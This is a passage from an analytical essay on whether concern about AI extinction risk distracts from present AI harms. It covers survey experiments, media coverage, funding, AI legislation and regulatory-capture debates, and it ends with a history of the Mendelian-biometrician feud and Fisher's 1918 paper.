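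The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected views of present harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

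| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
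| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The other change, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, is what the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't reappear in the third experiment. The unadjusted P values from the third experiment imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the three measures. However, all of that experiment's participants were American, so the British half of the second experiment may have reacted differently.

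People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, so many respondents may not have taken existential harm to mean the literal end of humanity.

The experiments have limits that Hoes and Gilardi's title doesn't convey. Reading five headlines once is very different from reading such headlines for three years. The control group had lived through the publicity of 2023, so the idea of extinction by AI wasn't new to them. Respondents could also give every danger an eight, whereas the distraction argument is about scarce resources such as attention. Hoes put the finding more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talk about distant dangers does not "automatically" make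 people less alert to current ones.

People's behaviour outside experiments supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis that Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, did in late 2023. Grunewald compared Google searches before and after that spring's news about extinction, and estimated how much interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, and to reduce searches for copyright and "AI ethics". The reductions were small, and searches for both topics still rose over the period. Grunewald admits that the causal model behind the estimates is unlikely to be right.

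### What the press covered

Existential risk has had less news coverage than its prominence in the dispute suggests. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, compared with 13.6% for privacy, 13.0% for bias and discrimination, and about a quarter for economic risks such as job losses. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

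The best support for the distraction argument in these data is that environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk, even though Gebru and Bender had raised it in 2021. But this doesn't show that extinction stories replaced environmental ones, and the sample ends before much of the public opposition to data centres. The same three researchers later sorted coverage from six countries using a different list of risks, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), and found that social, economic and environmental risks together received the most attention.

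These counts are approximate. A language model sorted the articles, and its categories often differed from those of the human annotators. Paywalls excluded many other articles, so leading newspapers may be missing. The method also counts a front-page story and a short website item equally.

Articles that attack talk of extinction also count as coverage of extinction, and there were many. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public assesses risk, quotes two from the summer of 2023: the *Nature* editorial and a *Washington Post* report that dismissed the danger as "purely hypothetical". Readers of such articles learned about both extinction and present harms.

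A single total for almost three years can't show whether stories about present harms became rarer when extinction was in the news. Testing the argument properly would require weekly counts.

### What moves people to act

People may worry about a danger without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so people had to choose between messages rather than rate each one.

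Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

The researchers are campaigners from a think tank, the communications agency Blue State, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They believe the risk of extinction is real, and want to use worries about jobs and children to build public demand for rules that would reduce it. Their finding is more credible in one way, because it was unfavorable to the message they care about most. But they tested only three messages for each theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental-health theme. Better-written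 warnings about extinction might have scored higher.

If extinction moves people so little, talking about it seems unlikely to distract them from concerns about jobs and children. That may have changed since the tests, which took place almost a year before the executives' calls for a slowdown. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that elites mostly decide policy on issues the public cares little about. Extinction talk could therefore distract ministers and foundation directors even if it doesn't distract voters.

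### Money and lawmakers' time

Surveys of the public can't test whether talk of extinction diverts money and legislative time from present harms. A person can worry about extinction and bias equally, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a committee has limited time for hearings. The people who set budgets and legislative calendars respond to lobbying, deadlines and elections as well as to public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes the same point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

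Grunewald looked for signs that work on present harms had lost funding and found none. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR also grew, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But these are a few grants made within months of the publicity, and foundations plan further ahead than that, so the grants may not reflect its effect. Funding for AI safety has since grown enormously, but this is evidence of distraction only if the donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms.

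The evidence about lawmakers is thinner. Grunewald points out, as do Swoboda and colleagues, that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. But three of the four risk sessions at the UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald and Swoboda's team both defend the summit by arguing that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, as climate summits do. That is reasonable, but the summit still took ministers' time, and neither source examined how the ministers would otherwise have spent it.

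A House of Lords committee judged the fears of extinction exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI rules. The article adds that neither side's priorities suit poorer countries very well. In Kenya, for example, organised misinformation was doing damage before today's language models existed.

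Researchers could use public records to test whether talk of extinction draws lawmakers' attention from present harms. They could count the hearings, witnesses and bills on bias, privacy and working conditions before and after spring 2023, and compare the counts with those for a technology that prompted no talk of extinction.

### Whether companies do it on purpose

The claim that executives deliberately use talk of extinction to divert attention from present harms is the hardest version of the argument to test, because it depends on what they intend. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story the industry itself has imposed, though the idea is older than the industry.

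Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. They argue that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. The comparison with tobacco is weak, though, because admitting that cigarettes kill does not promote them, while an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful.

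They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. They take this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of any harm. But a company could talk freely about vague future dangers while keeping its staff quiet about specific present ones.

A better objection is that some companies have made the distraction argument themselves. Around the time of the UK summit, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out current problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on doomsday. A company that doesn't want limits on powerful models has a good reason to call talk of extinction a distraction. Suspicion about motives therefore applies to both positions, and we can't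 use it to decide which is right.

### Whether the two worries help each other

Some people go further and claim that concern about extinction increases concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this intuitive, because anyone who takes catastrophe seriously has to consider the many ways it could come about. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, people who read about extinction became slightly more convinced that AI could cause present harms. The effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction, so the evidence that the public responds this way is also weak.

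Narayanan is the best-known researcher to have abandoned the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between the opinions of individuals, which the paper had tested, and the influence of campaigning coalitions on policy. He thought the fear of distraction had proved unfounded in both cases, and that the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

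The two concerns can still conflict over particular measures. Someone worried about bias might spend a limited budget on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about loss of control might consider that useless. Keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies might slow a dangerous race, but it would concentrate power in the companies that ethics researchers most distrust. Some safety advocates complain that attention to present harms distracts from the risk of extinction, or that politicians hostile to ethics campaigns now distrust anything called "safety". Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't settle these complaints, because it concerns only the effect of extinction talk on concern about present harms.

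If concern about present harms and concern about extinction do reinforce each other, the safety community may benefit most. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK summit. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the rise, but news of a present harm seems to have prompted searches that two years of warnings about extinction had not.

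## How the rivalry affects laws and policy

Since 2023, campaigners against AI's present harms and campaigners against the risk of human extinction from AI have lobbied the same ministers and legislators, sometimes together and sometimes against each other. They had the least success when a government could please one side and ignore the other, and the most when someone tried to stop governments from regulating AI at all.

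### The Bletchley summit

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups organised the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. They complained that Sunak had planned a closed-door event about the remote existential risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. They said he had left out the people AI was already affecting, such as workers fired by algorithms and loan applicants whom algorithms judged by their postcode.

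The letter came too late to change the programme. The 28 countries at the summit, and the European Union, did sign a declaration that mentioned fairness, bias and privacy alongside "catastrophic" harm. But the summit's lasting products came mostly from the safety agenda: the UK's AI Safety Institute, a series of further summits and an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. (Bengio's report also covers bias, jobs and the environment.)

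By the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title and made room for jobs, public-interest AI and the environment. This time the safety side complained, and Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity". The US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so the two agendas competed for time there, whether or not they compete for public concern.

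### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to turn the safety agenda into law. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

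In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of large AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. His objection resembled AI ethics researchers' arguments for regulating how people use AI, but he used it as a reason to reject rules for the companies that build AI systems.

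The argument may not be why Newsom vetoed the bill, since technology companies had lobbied hard against it and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed it. AB 2930, the bill that best addressed the objection, would have made companies check automated decision tools for discrimination, but it died in the state Senate a month before the veto. California therefore rejected a leading bill from each agenda in the same year.

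The safety side recovered faster. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill of Wiener's, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too. By September 2026 the sponsors in all three states thought that, even with these laws, AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

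### What the UK institute dropped

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the UK institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The ethics agenda lost more from the change than the existential safety agenda did, because the institute went on studying loss of control and launched a fund for alignment research that summer.

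Both communities lost ground in Washington in 2025. *Wired* reported in March that the US standards agency had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers. A few months later, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. The officials involved showed little interest in the difference between the two communities.

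The ethics side's strongest grievance is over the code of practice for makers of general-purpose models that the European Union's AI Act required. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., FAccT 2026) argues that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The final version, published in July 2025, requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is close to the list a safety researcher would write. Extinction-related risks stayed in the code as requirements while human-rights protections became optional, but this doesn't show that one displaced the other. Companies had their own reasons to resist human-rights duties, which apply to many more of their products.

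### The vote on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened both agendas, because Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination and legislators in New York and California were working on bills on frontier AI.

Unions, child-safety groups, civil-rights organisations, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute all opposed the clause. So did 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and Amodei in the *New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

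This is the best evidence that the two sides can win when they want the same thing, but it is uncertain how much they contributed. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move against the clause, wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices, and many Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers. Opposing a ban is also easier than agreeing on a law, since each group can defend the law it prefers without considering the others. The win didn't last long, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

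### The regulatory capture charge

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". AI meets three conditions under which capture is more likely, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026): the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

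In October 2026, Gebru charged that the companies use fear of extinction to win the right to police themselves. The White House ceremony just before then supports her claim that they want to police themselves, because the voluntary standards they signed bind nobody. It provides less evidence that they use fear of extinction to achieve this. In the remarks that Goodman quotes, Trump praised the executives' brilliance and America's "very big lead", which don't suggest that he was frightened.

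Better evidence came two weeks later, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a dangerous model only by persuading a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was imprecise and that it would rewrite that part. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. A company that warns loudly about catastrophe had proposed a weak law to prevent it, much as Gebru would have predicted. But safety advocates were among the draft's fiercest critics, and Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety.

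In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use the language of either community to avoid regulation. They argue that companies use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. They also argue that tools promoted as protecting privacy or reducing bias can help companies put data outside the reach of existing law.

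*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture happens. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss. The distraction argument is a claim about agenda-setting, so the experts' concern makes it plausible, but 17 opinions can't establish how often such distraction happens.

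Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common arguments that accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles), that it is red tape (15%) and that the national interest requires a light touch. None of these arguments depends on fear of extinction. Companies that want to avoid rules seem to rely mostly on arguments that any industry uses.

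These counts are somewhat uncertain. Two people annotated each article separately and at first chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

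### Whether company opposition answers the charge

Defenders of the safety community often reply that companies can't be using warnings of extinction to capture regulators, because the companies have fought bills that safety advocates wrote. The companies' record supports the premise. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, has helped fund a political group that attacked Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, according to The Ezra Klein Show. Anthropic, however, funds a rival group that is friendlier to regulation.

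Whether this refutes the charge depends on which kind of capture the critic means. Some critics think that big companies want heavy rules, such as licences, that only they can afford to follow. The fight over SB 1047 is good evidence against that, at least for the companies that opposed it. Gebru's charge is that companies use talk of future danger to get weak, voluntary rules in place of enforceable ones. A company doing that would resist any binding bill, including a safety bill, so its opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with her account.

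The record weakens the claim that safety advocates work for the companies' benefit. Safety advocates wrote SB 1047, and the companies tried to defeat it. People can sincerely fear extinction and campaign for binding law while an executive uses the same fear to promote a voluntary code.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Gebru agrees with him about Anthropic's motives, but he wanted fewer rules and she wants existing ones enforced. The ethics community also receives industry money. Birhane and colleagues, who belong to it, point out that large technology companies sponsor its conferences, FAccT and AIES, and employ many of the people who organise and attend them.

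### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, gathered religious groups, unions, conservative commentators and progressive campaigners in New Orleans. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published on 4 March. It contains 33 principles (some accounts give 34) under five headings, from keeping humans in charge to making companies accountable. Signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so they could sign without accepting every line (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

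Some principles come directly from the safety agenda, including a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, and a requirement that operators can switch powerful systems off. Others would suit AI ethics, such as honest descriptions of what a system can do, rights over personal data, legal liability for defects and a rule that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a criticism similar to the one Gebru and Torres make of TESCREAL.

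The coalition was broad, but academic AI ethics groups were much less visible in it. The declaration's website lists 313 organisations and 908 individuals, including Bengio, Steve Bannon, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. In the launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) names ten supporting organisations, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group. The ten include neither the AI Now Institute nor DAIR, nor any academic AI ethics group, though Hardin's list is only a selection. The clearest link to AI ethics is Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and signed as an individual.

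Ethics researchers had reasons to hold back besides distrust of the organiser. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, racial or gender bias, or the environment, which are central subjects of the field. To fill such gaps, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed with a supplementary statement that adds civil rights, collective bargaining and copyright, and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The AFL-CIO had also signed the 2023 letter against the agenda of the Bletchley summit, which was about existential risk. Less than three years later, it backed a declaration by an institute that campaigns on that risk.

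The institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, of whom 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. The institute is itself a campaigner, and the second option was easy to dislike. The poll shows that the message is popular, but it doesn't show which of the 33 principles voters would give up to get the others.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

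On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

In their complaint, the consumer advocates cite cyberattacks that AI agents have already carried out. They also warn that the companies' pursuit of machines as broadly capable as people could end in a permanent loss of control, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They quote the executives' own warnings about the destruction of humanity, using talk that Gebru calls marketing as evidence against the executives.

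The case relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, so the four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer. Showing such a loss is much easier than persuading a judge to halt a whole industry's research.

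The lawsuit covers a narrower range of present harms than AI ethics researchers study. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, which safety researchers have worked on for years. The document contains little that is relevant to someone whom a hiring program unfairly rejected.

### What the federal bills take from each side

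Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley tried to combine the two agendas in a framework they drew up in 2023. As the chairman described it at a Senate hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, the framework included licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, an independent regulator, and liability for products that breach privacy or violate civil rights. It never became law. The bills of 2026 focus on the companies that build the most powerful models.

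| Proposal | Main requirements | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Freezes laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July) | Model cards, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | Sets uniform national standards instead |
| FRONTIER Act (as revised) | A regulator that can evaluate and block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
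| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do unprompted to third parties | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

Both sides criticized the June draft. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The next version, the FRONTIER Act, had sponsors from both parties, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements. Transformer's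 *The strongest AI bills yet* covered the revised bill and its two rivals in early December.

These bills pursue the aims of the safety agenda with some tools from the ethics agenda. Mitchell and Gebru helped to invent the model card, and ethics researchers were auditing commercial systems years before anyone proposed auditing a frontier laboratory. Ethics researchers have also long demanded liability for harm. But the rules would mostly protect potential victims of a catastrophe. The June draft left most deployers, the employers, lenders and other organisations that use AI, outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). A company could comply fully while its customers continued to use biased software to reject people.

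Many on the ethics side want different policies. The AI Now Institute's road map begins with how the industry works against ordinary people's interests, then turns to organising workers and a "zero-trust" policy, under which companies would have to prove their systems harmless. The technology journalist Paris Marx argued for rules aimed at current harms in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, an interview published by Goodman (2026). But the MONITOR Act's proposal to require approval before release puts the burden of proof on companies, as the zero-trust policy does, so the two communities would apply much the same rule to different products.

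Neither AI ethics nor AI existential safety researchers have achieved much in Washington. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Whether the rivalry cost either side influence

Advocates have joined forces more readily than researchers. As early as May 2023, a lawyer from a digital-policy group told Democracy Now! that Gebru, Mitchell and the leading safety researcher Stuart Russell had all been warning about the lack of safeguards. Unions and consumer groups have worked with anyone who would help them. But when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark in 2026, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, mocked it in a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), calling it a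 stop on his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has spent his career attacking corporate power and would seem a natural ally for them.

Advocates such as union officials can agree more easily than researchers because they need to settle only what a law should require, while researchers argue about why it is needed and whose evidence supports it. Advocates can also form a coalition without the researchers, but the content of their work is weaker as a result. The 2026 declaration, for example, omits discrimination, and most of the people best placed to insist on including it were not among its prominent backers.

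The rivalry probably reduced the ethics side's influence over texts like these, but it is much harder to show that it kept either side from getting a law passed. Congress has tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law, though privacy researchers have had no comparable feud. Industry lobbying and Trump's return to office would have made AI laws difficult to pass even without the rivalry, and both communities lost influence in Washington in 2025. A united movement might also have been easier to defeat, since opponents could have attacked one large bill more easily than a dozen small ones. Conservatives who signed a declaration about children and superintelligence might have refused to sign one about racial bias.

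State legislatures offer the best chance of testing whether joint support helps bills pass, because they consider hundreds of AI bills a year. Researchers could compare bills endorsed by groups from both communities with similar bills endorsed by groups from only one. They would have to account for groups' preference for endorsing bills that already look likely to pass, which would make joint support seem more effective than it is. Interviews with legislators could help, but politicians have reasons to give inaccurate accounts of their decisions. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 gives the reasons he chose to make public, and only he could say whether he would have signed the bill if the ethics community had campaigned for it.

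## How earlier scientific feuds ended

Nobody can observe how AI policy would have developed without the rivalry, but historians know how some earlier scientific feuds turned out. Statisticians and geneticists fought over heredity in the 1900s. Biologists later fought over how to classify species, whether evolution explains human behaviour, and why people should protect nature. The disputes that were mainly about facts or methods ended when one theory absorbed the other or one side took over the field. The disputes that were partly about values never really ended, though people found ways to work despite them. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and some other feuds don't fit this pattern.

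### Biometricians against Mendelians

The biometricians studied heredity with statistics. The best known were Karl Pearson, a London statistician, and Raphael Weldon, an Oxford zoologist. Like Francis Galton before them, they measured traits such as height and calculated how closely relatives resembled each other. They thought evolution proceeded by the selection of small differences, while William Bateson, a Cambridge biologist, thought it needed larger jumps. Weldon and Bateson were already arguing about this in print in 1894.

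In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments, which had shown that peas inherit traits such as round or wrinkled seeds through separate units, now called genes, that don't blend when plants cross. According to Nordmann's *Darwinians at War*, Bateson first read Mendel's paper on a train to a lecture and discussed it there. Bateson and his followers, the Mendelians, saw the peas as good evidence that heredity works in distinct steps. The biometricians could answer that human height varies continuously.

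The quarrel peaked in August 1904, at a meeting of the British Association in Cambridge. Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* reconstructs the exchange from the reports. Bateson used his presidential address to call the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next day Weldon dismissed Mendel's mechanism as "cumbrous and undemonstrable". Pearson proposed a three-year truce, arguing that only investigation could settle the matter. By Pearson's account, Bateson refused, and held up volumes of the biometricians' journal as proof of their folly. Bad relations had led the biometricians to found that journal, *Biometrika*, after a rejection, according to Aldrich, a historian of statistics.

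Researchers who tried to reconcile the two sides had a hard time. In 1902 George Udny Yule, a statistician who had worked for Pearson, wrote that the two theories were compatible and that much of the argument came from Bateson misreading Galton and Pearson. Arthur Darbishire, a student of Weldon's, bred mice to test Mendel's theory, and some of the results supported it. He came to think that Mendel's theory was true of individuals and the biometricians' of populations. He also wrote a fable about the 1904 meeting, in which a young man tells the rival wizards that both may be right and pleases neither side. Even Weldon was trying to combine the two approaches in a book he had not finished when he died in 1906.

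### Fisher's proof

The statistician Ronald Fisher was ten when biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900. His 1918 paper, *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, answered the two main objections to applying Mendel's theory to traits like height, which were that height varies smoothly and that relatives resemble each other more than Mendel's rules seemed to allow.

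To see how separate genes can produce smooth variation, suppose that a gene comes in two equally common forms, "tall" and "ordinary". Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, and each tall copy adds a fixed amount to a person's height. If only one gene affects height, a quarter of people have no tall copies, half have one and a quarter have two, so there are only three possible heights.

Now suppose ten genes affect height. People have between 0 and 20 tall copies. About 18% have exactly ten, 74% have between eight and twelve, and roughly one in a million has all 20. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of genes while keeping the overall spread realistic, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres.

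| Genes affecting height | Possible heights | Gap between neighbouring heights | Share of people at the greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9.9 cm | 25% |
| 10 | 21 | 3.1 cm | About one in a million |
| 100 | 201 | 1.0 cm | Effectively nobody |

With 100 genes the steps are so small that differences in diet and illness would hide them. Fisher proved this even when the genes differ in importance and their forms aren't equally common. He used the fact that the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent causes add up. As the number of genes $n$ grows, the distribution approaches the bell-shaped normal curve, and the standard measures of its departure from that curve shrink roughly as $1/n$.

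The same example explains why relatives resemble each other. A parent with 14 tall copies out of 20 has four more than average. The child gets half of the parent's copies, including seven tall ones on average, and about five tall ones from the other parent. That makes 12, or two more than average. Because the child inherits half of the parent's advantage on average, the correlation between parents and children is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

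Pearson had calculated a much lower figure in 1904, because he assumed that tall copies were completely dominant, so that one had the same effect as two. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, give Fisher's results in modern notation:

$$r_{\text{parent, child}} = \frac{V_A}{2V_T} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{siblings}} = \frac{V_A}{2V_T} + \frac{V_D}{4V_T}$$

Here $V_T$ is the total variance of the trait, $V_A$ is the part due to the additive effects of genes, and $V_D$ is the part due to dominance. Under Pearson's assumptions, $V_A$ is two-thirds of the total and $V_D$ one-third, so the correlations are 0.33 for parent and child and 0.42 for siblings. The measured correlations for height were 0.51 and 0.54. Yule pointed out in 1906 that dropping the assumption of complete dominance would close most of the gap. Fisher also allowed for tall people tending to marry each other,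 which makes relatives more alike.

He then checked the theory against numbers he hadn't used to fit it. He used the resemblance between parents and children and between husbands and wives to calculate how closely siblings should resemble each other, assuming that the environment had no effect. For height he got 0.536, against a measured 0.543. For forearm length he got 0.473, against 0.462. He did worse on arm span, with 0.496 against 0.535, a miss of about two standard errors.

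Fisher was wrong about some details. He thought it very unlikely that even 5% of the variance in height had causes other than heredity, while Charlesworth and Edwards put the genetic share at about 80%. They also say that siblings' extra resemblance, which Fisher attributed to dominance, probably comes mostly from growing up together. But he was right on the central point, that height depends on many genes with small effects.

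### What ended the quarrel over heredity

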